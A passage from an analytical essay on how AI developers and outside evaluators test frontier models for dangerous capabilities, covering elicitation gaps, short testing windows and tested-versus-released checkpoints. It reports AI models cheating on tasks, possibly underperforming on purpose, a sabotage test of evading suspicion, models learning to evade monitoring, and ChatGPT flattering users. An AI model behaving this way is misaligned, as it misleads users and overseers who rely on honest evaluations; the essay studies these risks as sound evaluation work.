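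| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test; score thresholds for individual tests | Full elicitation conditions; margins of error on the virology test; an example from its private weapons questions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Margins of error on the virology test | Full elicitation conditions; human scores |

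Some of the missing information was easy to find elsewhere. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The virology comparison unfairly favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Still, the human scores make the below-threshold finding look much less obvious than it did in the original chart.

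OpenAI's choice of answer format hid o3's improvement over o1 on the virology test. OpenAI had the models choose one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI released the o3 report, but Anthropic had already used the harder format for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better prompts or more attempts might not have revealed o3's improvement if scores in the easier format were already close to the highest it could usefully measure.

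These omissions do not prove that the companies' elicitation was poor. Reed and colleagues suggested that the companies might have withheld details because they could help attackers or had commercial value. They proposed that developers give the full details to an independent organization, which could then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice. They also warned that three reports from spring 2025 might not represent later ones. The companies wrote those three reports before the standard existed.

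Without details of the elicitation, though, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that make claims about AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". This may go too far for very weak models, which would fail under any setup, but it fairly describes a finding that a model is just below a threshold.

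### Charges about 2026 models

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns automated AI research, but it qualified its confidence in that conclusion. Its models had reached the top of most of its automated tests for this ability, so those tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

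The most important question in Anthropic's staff survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. This in effect asked staff to estimate the elicitation gap. METR's external *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so even if all of them had chosen it, the risk could have been anywhere between zero and one half. Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic questioned them further and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, but one of them never directly answered the question.

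METR also doubted that employees could judge the limits of elicitation for a model they had not used much. Its own trials of AI tools in software development had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affected their work. It nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR based this conclusion largely on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible report of such automation. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

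Anthropic itself said it had under-elicited Opus 4.6 on another test, which measured whether the model could sabotage its users by taking harmful actions rarely enough to avoid suspicion. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, quotes Anthropic's admission that the model was "clearly under-elicited at this task" and that the company had no other test ready. Mowshowitz also highlighted the admission in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The result was therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, although Anthropic did tell readers not to rely on it.

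External evaluators can under-elicit models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had based its published estimates of time horizons for hacking on runs of at most 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) raised the limit to 50 million, and the estimated horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI defined these horizons by an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. It also found that no model could complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the old limit.

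Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the models' strongest results, because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The reviewers found the same practice across the industry. This is not evidence of under-elicitation, and Anthropic's testers may even have gotten more out of the models than ordinary users could. But outsiders still cannot check the quality of the elicitation.

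*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chemical and biological tests might either underestimate or overestimate the risk. Both can be right, because a test that omits the practical difficulties of building a weapon can overstate the risk even when the model was under-elicited.

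### The developers' reply

For o1, OpenAI said it tried to test the "worst known case" by using versions without safety training and by applying additional custom training, scaffolds and prompts. It still called the results a lower bound on the risk, because other prompts, more training, longer runs or different scaffolds might reveal more. It gave this as a reason to release models gradually and monitor how people used them. The *Financial Times* later raised doubts about how much custom training OpenAI was doing.

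Anthropic reported similar work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its testers studied failed attempts, revised the prompts to address them, and gave the model examples of how to use its tools. They also tried different prompt lengths, self-reflection and an external memory. In a trial that measured whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, participants used a version without safeguards. These measures are evidence that the companies did more than run a test once and publish the score, but they do not show that the companies fixed enough of the failures. Using a helpful-only model, for instance, removes refusals, but the model may still call tools in the wrong format.

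Developers can also fairly reply to critics who ask for proof of full elicitation that nobody, including METR, can supply it. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR acknowledges that there is "no way to prove" that an elicitation technique cannot be improved, and that it had used only basic elicitation on that model.

The main cost of better elicitation is probably staff time. At about $10 per run, the average in AISI's March 2026 hacking tests, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, which is very little for a leading developer. Reading the failed attempts, finding out what went wrong, changing the scaffold and running everything again takes longer. Stein-Perlman accepted that better elicitation was costly but thought that explaining the results would be easy, so the cost of elicitation does not excuse the missing explanations.

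### When a lower bound is enough

If a developer calls a score a lower bound, that score alone cannot show that the model is below a risk threshold. Let *L* be the measured score, *C* the model's true capability on the same scale, and *T* the score that corresponds to the threshold. A lower bound establishes that *C* is at least *L*, but a below-threshold finding requires *C* to be less than *T*. Even when *L* is less than *T*, *C* could be *T* or higher.

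It also needs the premise that the elicitation gap, *C* − *L*, is smaller than the margin, *T* − *L*. If a model scores 20% and the threshold is 50%, the finding holds as long as better elicitation would add less than 30 percentage points. OpenAI's warning that its results are lower bounds is therefore compatible with its findings, but only if OpenAI has grounds, beyond the warning itself, for thinking that the gap is smaller than the margin.

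Past results suggest how large a margin needs to be. In the comparisons in the previous section, switching between two working scaffolds usually changed a score by less than 10 points, while repairing a faulty connection between a model and its scaffold added 52 points. A margin of 30 points would therefore be reassuring if testers had already checked for spurious failures, but much less so otherwise. METR estimated that 70% of o1's failures were likely spurious, which suggested that this check was incomplete. A margin measured on single attempts may also disappear when an attacker can make many, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet software results illustrate.

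Some test results are too close to the threshold to show that a model falls below it, even if elicitation was adequate. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. It succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, and the threshold was 20%, or 6 of 30. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in 4 or fewer trials about 26% of the time. Anthropic described the result as below the threshold "but close to it". This test alone could not justify a below-threshold finding, but Anthropic also used several others.

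Anthropic handled the problem better in a test that covered the steps needed to obtain a dangerous virus. A score above 80% would indicate that the model had reached the threshold, but only a score below 50% would count as evidence that it had not. The gap left room for measurement error and better elicitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, which Anthropic accepted was inconclusive, whereas a single cut-off at 80% would have put the model below the threshold.

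Developers can also put more work into elicitation when a model is close to a risk threshold. GPT-5 was near OpenAI's High threshold in biology, so OpenAI also tested a more expensive version that works on several attempts in parallel. The same effort would add little for a model that cannot do the first steps of a task.

Testers can also support the extra premise by using advantages that attackers lack, such as the versions without safety training that Barnett and Thiergart had in mind. The METR staff member who commented on o1 also suggested a small amount of fine-tuning. But a popular model's users vastly outnumber its testers and have months to improve their scaffolds. The same METR staff member expected such improvements to raise o1's coding performance after release. A margin that was wide enough at release may therefore need reassessment later.

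Evaluators have often relied on evidence from outside the tests. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, mainly because of what it already knew about the abilities and limits of similar models. It did not think its own tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, were enough to rule out those risks. Such knowledge can justify a below-threshold finding when a new model closely resembles models that people have used for months, but it is much weaker support when the new model is a large advance on its predecessors.

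## Charges that testers had too little time

METR wrote that it received the GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before the release, so its results could affect OpenAI's decision only if it ran and analysed its tests within that week. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes METR's work as "quick experiments" in a scaffold optimized for a different model, o1. Adapting the scaffold to o1 had greatly improved that model's score, but OpenAI mentions no such work for GPT-4.5.

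Critics think short tests miss abilities that longer tests would find. Whether they are right depends on what testers would do with the extra time.

### What testers do with their time

An external evaluator first connects the model to its own scaffold, checks that the tools, token limits and automatic scoring work, and runs its tests once. Staff can't tell from the scores alone why the model failed a task, so they read the transcripts to look for spurious failures, change the prompts or scaffold, and run the tests again. They may repeat this several times, and they then need multiple runs of the final setup to estimate success rates precisely. For some studies, they also have to recruit and supervise human participants. Finally, the evaluator has to write up its findings early enough for the developer to act on them.

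Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer testing periods let evaluators design tests for a particular model, adapt and debug them, and run them again. They add that more time can also correct results that overstate a danger, so a longer testing period may lower or raise a score.

Some of these steps take the same time however long the window is, so halving a window can remove much more than half of the repair work. As an invented example, suppose that connecting the model takes one day, the first runs two, the write-up two, and each round of reading, repairing and rerunning three. A seven-day window leaves two days for repairs, too few for one round. A 15-day window leaves time for three rounds, and a 20-day window for five. If each round fixes half of the remaining spurious failures,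 testers fix none of them in seven days, 88% in 15 days and 97% in 20, so extra time helps much less after the second week.

When time is short, testers are likely to drop first whatever they would have to build from scratch. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and had less than 12 days for testing. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes this case in a list of published testing dates. By declining, Apollo at least avoided presenting a rushed result as evidence that the model was safe.

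Developers sometimes reuse old tests instead of having people test a new model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused two sets of hostile prompts from its work on earlier models and did not have people attack the new one. Its stated reason was that the prompts were still difficult for models, not that it lacked time. On the first set, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51% of the time and o3-mini only 26%. OpenAI was not surprised by o3-mini's low score, because the prompts came from attacks on that model. By the same reasoning, new attacks on GPT-4.5 would probably have lowered its score too. These prompts test refusals rather than dangerous abilities, but any test reused from an older model may miss what is new about a later one.

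Once someone has written a test, repeating it takes little staff time, and many runs can happen at once. Models can also read transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But staff still have to write tests for abilities that no existing test covers and work out how to repair faulty setups. Studies with human participants can go only as fast as the participants work.

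Evaluators can also save substantial time and computing by repeating only some results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessors usually repeat only those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time if the first scores are roughly right. But if a broken scaffold puts a model's score far below the threshold, testers may see no reason to check it again.

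### The *Financial Times* report

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations, and that OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes the eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers. Sources also told the newspaper that they had been given six months to test GPT-4 and had found worrying capabilities only after two months.

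The two-month delay is the story's most direct evidence that long testing periods matter, since testers working at the same pace for only a few days would have missed those capabilities. But the outside experts OpenAI recruited tested GPT-4 largely by hand. By 2025 OpenAI had automated tests that it could run on a new model immediately, and these might have found the same capabilities much sooner. It is hard to say how much time a later team would have needed without knowing what the capabilities were.

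Eight people gave the same account, which is good evidence that testing time had shrunk and that some testers were worried. It is weaker evidence about the details, because the sources are anonymous and readers cannot tell which tests each person worked on, how much each knew directly, or how many of their colleagues disagreed. The most widely repeated phrases, "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", came from one person who was testing o3. A tester may also know that a test ended early without knowing what the missing work would have found.

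Published dates support the main claim. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model seven months later, which is consistent with six months of testing. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 match the description "just days". For o3, Jikguard reports that the newspaper's sources described a testing window of less than a week, while OpenAI says METR's work took 15 days. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI gave no durations for Apollo Research or the two government institutes that also tested o3.

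Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a similar complaint from 2024, a report that OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run its tests. Yet outside testers had been using versions of GPT-4o since early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch. Both accounts can be true if the safety team's own tests came last. A long published testing period therefore does not guarantee that testers had enough time for the tests that informed the release decision.

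The *Financial Times* also questioned whether OpenAI had kept its commitment to test customized versions of its models for dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Such testing requires special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, so it is hard to fit into a few days. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done it only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such results for newer models.

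OpenAI's description of its GPT-4.5 tests is consistent with this charge. OpenAI lists custom scaffolds and prompts among its elicitation methods, but mentions fine-tuning only as something that might reveal further abilities. The charge is less certain for o1, because OpenAI said it gave versions of that model additional custom training.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made the same criticism in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI for being the only developer to commit to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, but found limited evidence that it was doing so. He told the *Financial Times* that "the public deserves to know" if it was not, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

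OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. The lack of a standard doesn't answer Adler's point, which was about a commitment OpenAI had made itself. When OpenAI later did this kind of training on gpt-oss, it improved results on some biology tests but hardly helped with hacking. If o3 would have responded similarly, skipping the fine-tuning weakened the biology finding more than the cybersecurity one. The size of the effect is unclear because some of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals, which OpenAI had also done for o3.

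A former technical employee also complained that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints and then released a different model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. Its system cards confirm that METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, but also that OpenAI repeated its own automated tests on the final versions. Time pressure makes this problem hard to avoid, because outside testers who wait for the launch candidate may have only days left, while those who start earlier have more time but with a version that may differ from the released one.

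### METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI published METR's results when it released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both were longer than those of other public models and longer than METR had projected from earlier progress. METR detected attempts to cheat in roughly 1% of o3's runs and counted successful cheating as failure. It did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

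METR warned that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only "simple agent scaffolds". It expected more elicitation work to produce higher scores. Briefly's digest of a TechCrunch article quotes these warnings and reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

In its summary of METR's work, OpenAI warned more generally that testing a fully trained model allows outsiders to give only limited assurances, and that accounting for known elicitation gaps might be important. But it left out METR's statements that the scaffolds were simple and that better elicitation would probably raise the scores. It said the work lasted 15 days but didn't mention that METR considered this short. Someone who read only the system card would have had less reason to treat o3's time horizon as an underestimate.

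METR and OpenAI also described the length of the work differently. METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks", in a passage that miclchen quotes, while OpenAI gave a figure of 15 days. The two accounts may describe the same period if OpenAI meant working days, but they differ by six days if it meant calendar days.

OpenAI's description of the versions METR tested is also incomplete. OpenAI says outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". METR may have received the launch candidates too late to test them, or not at all.

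METR's expectation of higher scores was a forecast, but its earlier work on o1 gave it good grounds to make it. The time horizon measured for o3 is therefore probably an underestimate, though METR did not indicate in its statement by how much.

### Published testing windows

Developers and evaluators publish the length of some testing windows. miclchen compiled a list of many of the dates with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them, so figures below that rely on this list are less certain than those taken directly from system cards.

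| Model and release date | Tester | Published window | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the *Financial Times* | 6 months | Testing before release | The Decoder |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to the end of testing, three days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
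| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | METR's work on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | First access to release | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Testing | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints | miclchen |

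These figures use different start and end points. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had 22 days if the count ends at the first results, or 28 if it ends at the release. The six days reported for o1-preview leave out some preparation, because METR had received the smaller o1-mini six days earlier and could start setting up its tests on that. Other reports don't include the length of access. For example, METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and information METR received from OpenAI but not how long it had them.

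In the table, METR's windows for major OpenAI models grew from six days for o1-preview to four weeks for GPT-5, and the *Financial Times* story appeared in the middle of that increase. The six days for o1-preview show that OpenAI was already giving outside testers very short windows at least seven months before the story. But the table cannot show how much total effort OpenAI had cut, because a six-month campaign of expert testing and METR's automated tests are different kinds of work.

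Short windows are also common at other companies. The shortest in the table was for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version seven days before release, which the company called "fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues found that some recent windows were longer, but that external evaluators still generally had days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers have only rarely received access more than a few weeks before launch. Of the windows since 2024 in the table, only GPT-5's is about as long as the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

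### Whether automation and monitoring can replace time

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Developers can also argue that they test models throughout training and monitor them after release, so the last few days before release are only a small part of the work.

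Automation makes comparisons of testing time with GPT-4 misleading, because a few days of automated tests can now cover work that once took people weeks. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and repeated its automated tests on the launched version, but it described the results as lower bounds on the model's capabilities. Automation speeds up the runs between fixes to the test setup, but it helps much less with working out what to fix.

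Automated tests also find only the problems that someone has written a test for. In spring 2025, ChatGPT began flattering users and encouraging delusions. Adler wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI had missed the problem because it had not run the right tests. Another month of the same tests would not have helped. This gives reason to doubt both that automation is enough and that a developer's testing can be judged only by how long it lasted.

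METR supports part of the case for testing during training. It said in its warnings about both GPT-4.5 and o3 that testing models during development might be important for stronger assurances. Such testing lets developers prepare scaffolds and fix spurious failures before the final version exists, but outside testers benefit only if the developer shares its access or results. OpenAI gave METR some of its internal results for both models, and OpenAI said this had made METR's findings on GPT-4.5 more robust. However, OpenAI chose which results to share, so METR's check was not fully independent.

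Monitoring a model after release provides evidence that a short test cannot, because many more people use it, in more ways. OpenAI now relies on such measures to address the risk of persuasion, and Goldman and Kahn reported that it would no longer test new models for that risk before release. This approach is much harder to defend for biological weapons, where a single success could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed. It also gives a developer little control over an open model such as gpt-oss, which users can run on their own computers.

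A staged release reduces some of these problems by letting the developer watch the model in real use before releasing it widely. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, as Anthropic had done with its Mythos model in April. However, partners trying to get useful work done may not look for the model's most dangerous abilities, so their use is a poor replacement for adversarial tests.

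Longer testing windows also burden developers, who have to assign staff to support outside testers and may have to delay a release, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The extra time is easier to justify when testers have specific failures to fix or new experiments to run than when they would only repeat finished tests.

Some risks also arise before any release window begins. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR warned that further training might teach models to evade monitoring instead of removing their bad behaviour. It called ruling this out "impossible" in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. More time with a finished model would not give them that access.

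## Charges that the tested model was not the released model

Outside testers who start early to get more time often test a version that is never released. Developers face the same problem with their own slow tests, such as those that need human raters. How much the difference matters depends on what the developer changed after the test.

### What changes between checkpoints

A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then uses post-training to teach it to reason at length, follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Late checkpoints normally share the same base model and differ only in the last rounds of post-training.

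Even a small difference of this kind can change some scores a great deal. A model needs to give only one correctly formatted answer to a multiple-choice question, but it may have to issue dozens of commands to break into a server, and the scaffold can run only those in the format it expects. If a task takes *n* commands and the model formats each one correctly with probability *q*, the probability that it makes no formatting errors is *q*^*n*. For 30 commands, raising *q* from 98% to 99.5% raises this probability from 55% to 86%, compared with a gain of 1.5 percentage points on a question that needs a single answer. The calculation exaggerates the effect for most real tests, because a good scaffold reports a formatting error and lets the model try again.

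Feedback does not always solve the problem, though. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test in which models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers. o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected poor instruction-following, because the model often tried to use a tool that did not exist, even after repeated examples and corrections. A later checkpoint that called the right tool might have scored well above zero even if it were no better at programming.

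Post-training can also raise or lower scores. When OpenAI had two versions of o1-preview look up a virus genome in a public archive, the released version always succeeded and the version without safety training always failed. On a task that involved ordering DNA through a web browser, o3-mini succeeded in 92% of runs without safety training and in none with it, presumably because the safety-trained version refused. Each figure comes from only about ten runs of a single task, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

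### The o1 system card, 5 to 19 December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card showing that it often did worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced. o1 did worse on the hacking challenges and on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. With ten attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them and o1 in about 24%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults to fix, o1 scored 40.9% and o1-preview 41.3%.

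The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said publicly that o1 was worse than its predecessor by OpenAI's own measures. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way" and was unsure why OpenAI had not communicated this better.

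In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz collected these exchanges and made the main charge, that on the day OpenAI released o1 it published safety tests under o1's name that described a substantially weaker model. He thought this defeated the purpose of a system card, which is to check a model for dangerous capabilities before people can use it. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but he had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

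Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI had not disclosed the mismatch was only partly right. In the original card, OpenAI called the model in its risk tests "near-final", at the end of a paragraph about its ratings, and said that METR had evaluated an earlier checkpoint. It also warned that scores for the model in use might "vary slightly". But it did not describe what changed before release or tell readers that the change was likely to raise some scores. The disclosure was inadequate because a careful reader could easily miss it. Mowshowitz wrote a whole first draft before he understood that the results came from another version, and even then he assumed that METR had tested the final o1.

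On 17 December, OpenAI (2024) announced a third version in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*. It was releasing this newly post-trained o1 to outside developers and would soon put it into ChatGPT. OpenAI said this version improved the model's behaviour while "maintaining the frontier capabilities" evaluated in the system card.

Two days later, OpenAI added a section to the card naming the two checkpoints it had tested. It had used "o1-near-final-checkpoint" for all the tests behind its risk ratings and for external red teaming, in which outside experts look for harmful behaviour. It had used "o1-dec5-release" for its other safety tests, including those for refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias. A footnote excluded the 17 December version from the card, although OpenAI had told programmers that this version kept the capabilities the card described.

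The amendment confirmed the central charge, since none of the scores behind o1's risk ratings came from the released model. It also showed that Mowshowitz was wrong to attribute o1's refusal results to the earlier checkpoint. They came from the released model, as did the decline on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. He had hoped that the released model had reversed that decline.

The apparent decline on StrongReject also depends on which version of the card is used. A detailed table in the original card gives o1-preview a score of 0.84 and o1 a score of 0.72. The amended card corrects o1-preview's score to 0.66, so o1 now looks more resistant than o1-preview even though its own score did not change.

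OpenAI left o1's hacking scores and risk ratings unchanged. It also kept a statement that red teamers had used "various snapshots" of o1 between October and early December. This seems to contradict the new section, which attributes all external red teaming to a single checkpoint. OpenAI had noted in the original o1 card that its o1-preview results came from the final version of that model, whereas the o1-preview card had used a near-final one. Readers who saw o1 score lower than o1-preview were therefore comparing an unfinished version of o1 with the final o1-preview.

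### Whether the earlier results carried over

OpenAI argued that its earlier results still applied to the model it released on 5 December. It wrote that the base model had not changed and that later post-training had made only incremental improvements, including in following formats and instructions.

An unchanged base model is weak evidence that abilities stayed the same. The main advance in o1 was its long reasoning, which OpenAI produced through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Post-training also greatly improved the GPT-4 agents that METR studied. The argument therefore depends on how small the later changes were and which abilities they affected.

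OpenAI said o1 scored low on the hacking tests largely because it followed instructions less well than o1-preview, and then improved o1's instruction-following before release. If that explanation was right, the released model would probably have scored higher on the same challenges than the published results show, although the Low rating could still be correct.

The rating still applies to the released model if the margin below the threshold is large enough to cover both the elicitation gap and any gain since the test. The two can overlap. If testers have already worked around a model's formatting errors with better prompts and a more forgiving scaffold, further training to remove those errors will add little to the score. If they have not, the released model may succeed unaided at tasks that the tested model could have done with better prompts and scaffolding. OpenAI's argument therefore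 depends on how well it elicited the near-final checkpoint. METR found many likely spurious failures, including tool errors, in another early checkpoint, which is a reason to doubt the argument for agent tasks.

The argument is stronger for biology and chemistry, where many tests used written questions or conversations with experts. Tool formats matter little in such tests. In one study, specialists judged 34 scenarios in which a version of o1 without safety training tried to help design new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High. Slightly better formatting would probably not have changed many of those ratings, though better instruction-following might have made the model somewhat more useful in a long conversation.

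OpenAI could have tested its argument by running a sample of the same tests on both versions, with the same scaffold, number of attempts and token budget. The sample would need to include long agent tasks, where a late change is most likely to matter, and be large enough to distinguish a real difference from random variation. When Liu and Han reran an unchanged setup, a median of 13% of their hard software tasks came out differently. With that much variation, the measured difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on 100 tasks and about 3 on 500. Finding no difference on 100 tasks could therefore be enough evidence for a model far below a threshold, but not for one just under it.

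OpenAI published no such comparison with the amendment, writing only that it had "determined" that the earlier results applied. It had tested o1-preview in both near-final and final form, but it changed how it tested hacking ability between the two system cards, so their scores do not show the effect of the checkpoint alone.

The closest evidence is the score on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI used to assess model autonomy. OpenAI reported 40.9% for the near-final checkpoint and 48.9% for the version of 17 December. It listed o1-preview at 41.3% alongside both scores, which suggests that it used the same method. A gain of 8 points on about 500 tasks is roughly two and a half times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's scoring ignored empty answers unless all five of a model's attempts at a task were empty, so fewer empty answers would probably explain only part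 of the gain.

This comparison spans two rounds of changes, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain was already present on 5 December. It still shows that a few weeks of post-training could noticeably raise a score that fed into a risk rating. OpenAI's statement that the 17 December version maintained the capabilities in the card was accurate if it meant they had not declined, but a safety finding requires evidence that they had not risen much.

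Roon argued in defence that OpenAI now had to write system cards too often to keep revising them, and that the risk tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. The second point makes the mismatch worse, because an understated score in a safety test can hide a danger, whereas in an advertisement it mostly hurts the company. The automated tests were also fairly inexpensive to repeat, as OpenAI showed by repeating them for later models.

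### The US and UK institutes' disclaimer

The day before OpenAI amended its card, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, published a joint report on their own tests of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They said they had tested an early version that had problems with tool-calling and output formatting. They were more cautious about other versions, making no claims about them except that one better optimized for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

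The institutes had tried to fix these problems. They ran preliminary tests on a separate set of practice tasks and used the results to adjust their prompts and environments. When the full tests still showed some faults, they worked on the practice tasks again and repeated the full set. They also gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. They still expected real users to find further improvements, because the institutes' own access had been short.

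NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary from the US standards agency that housed the American institute, reports mixed results. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's private software engineering tasks, o1 solved 50% and the best comparison model 67%. Formatting trouble could explain some of the software engineering result, but these figures do not show how much. One of the UK hacking results is also uncertain, because the institutes' full report gives o1 a 46% success rate on challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", equal to the best comparison model, while NIST's summary gives it 36%.

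The institutes themselves were inconsistent about which version they had tested. Their disclaimer refers to a pre-release version that lacked some of the final safeguards, but their methods section describes the model as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". A reader who read only the methods section could conclude that they had tested the public model. Missing safeguards would also tend to raise scores, because the model would refuse less often, while poor formatting would tend to lower them.

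Nobody has published evidence that the institutes and OpenAI used the same early checkpoint. Still, the weakness the institutes described is similar to the one OpenAI said it had reduced before release. This independently supports the view that o1's scores on agent tasks were likely to rise.

### What about o1 pro?

Mowshowitz also charged that OpenAI had released o1 pro without covering it in the card. The o1 pro mode used more computing power to give more accurate answers, according to DevClass' *OpenAI releases API o1 model, with function calling and vision features*. OpenAI did not list o1 pro among the tested versions, even in the amended card.

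A mode like this can change what a model achieves without changing its trained weights, as can a larger token budget. Identifying what a tester measured therefore requires knowing the amount of computing, the system prompt and the tools, as well as the checkpoint's name.

OpenAI did allow for some extra computing in its tests by giving o1 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge and, on some multiple-choice tests, taking the most common of 32 answers. A person using o1 pro would often get a smaller advantage than that. But repeated attempts are a poor substitute for longer reasoning on tasks that a model cannot solve in a short run, and OpenAI warned that longer runs might reveal more. The charge that OpenAI published no risk tests of o1 pro therefore stands. Outsiders could not easily run their own tests either, because large automated tests require programmer access to pro mode, which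 OpenAI was still only promising on 17 December.

OpenAI's later test of the more expensive, parallel version of GPT-5 was the kind of test missing for o1 pro.

### Checkpoints in later system cards

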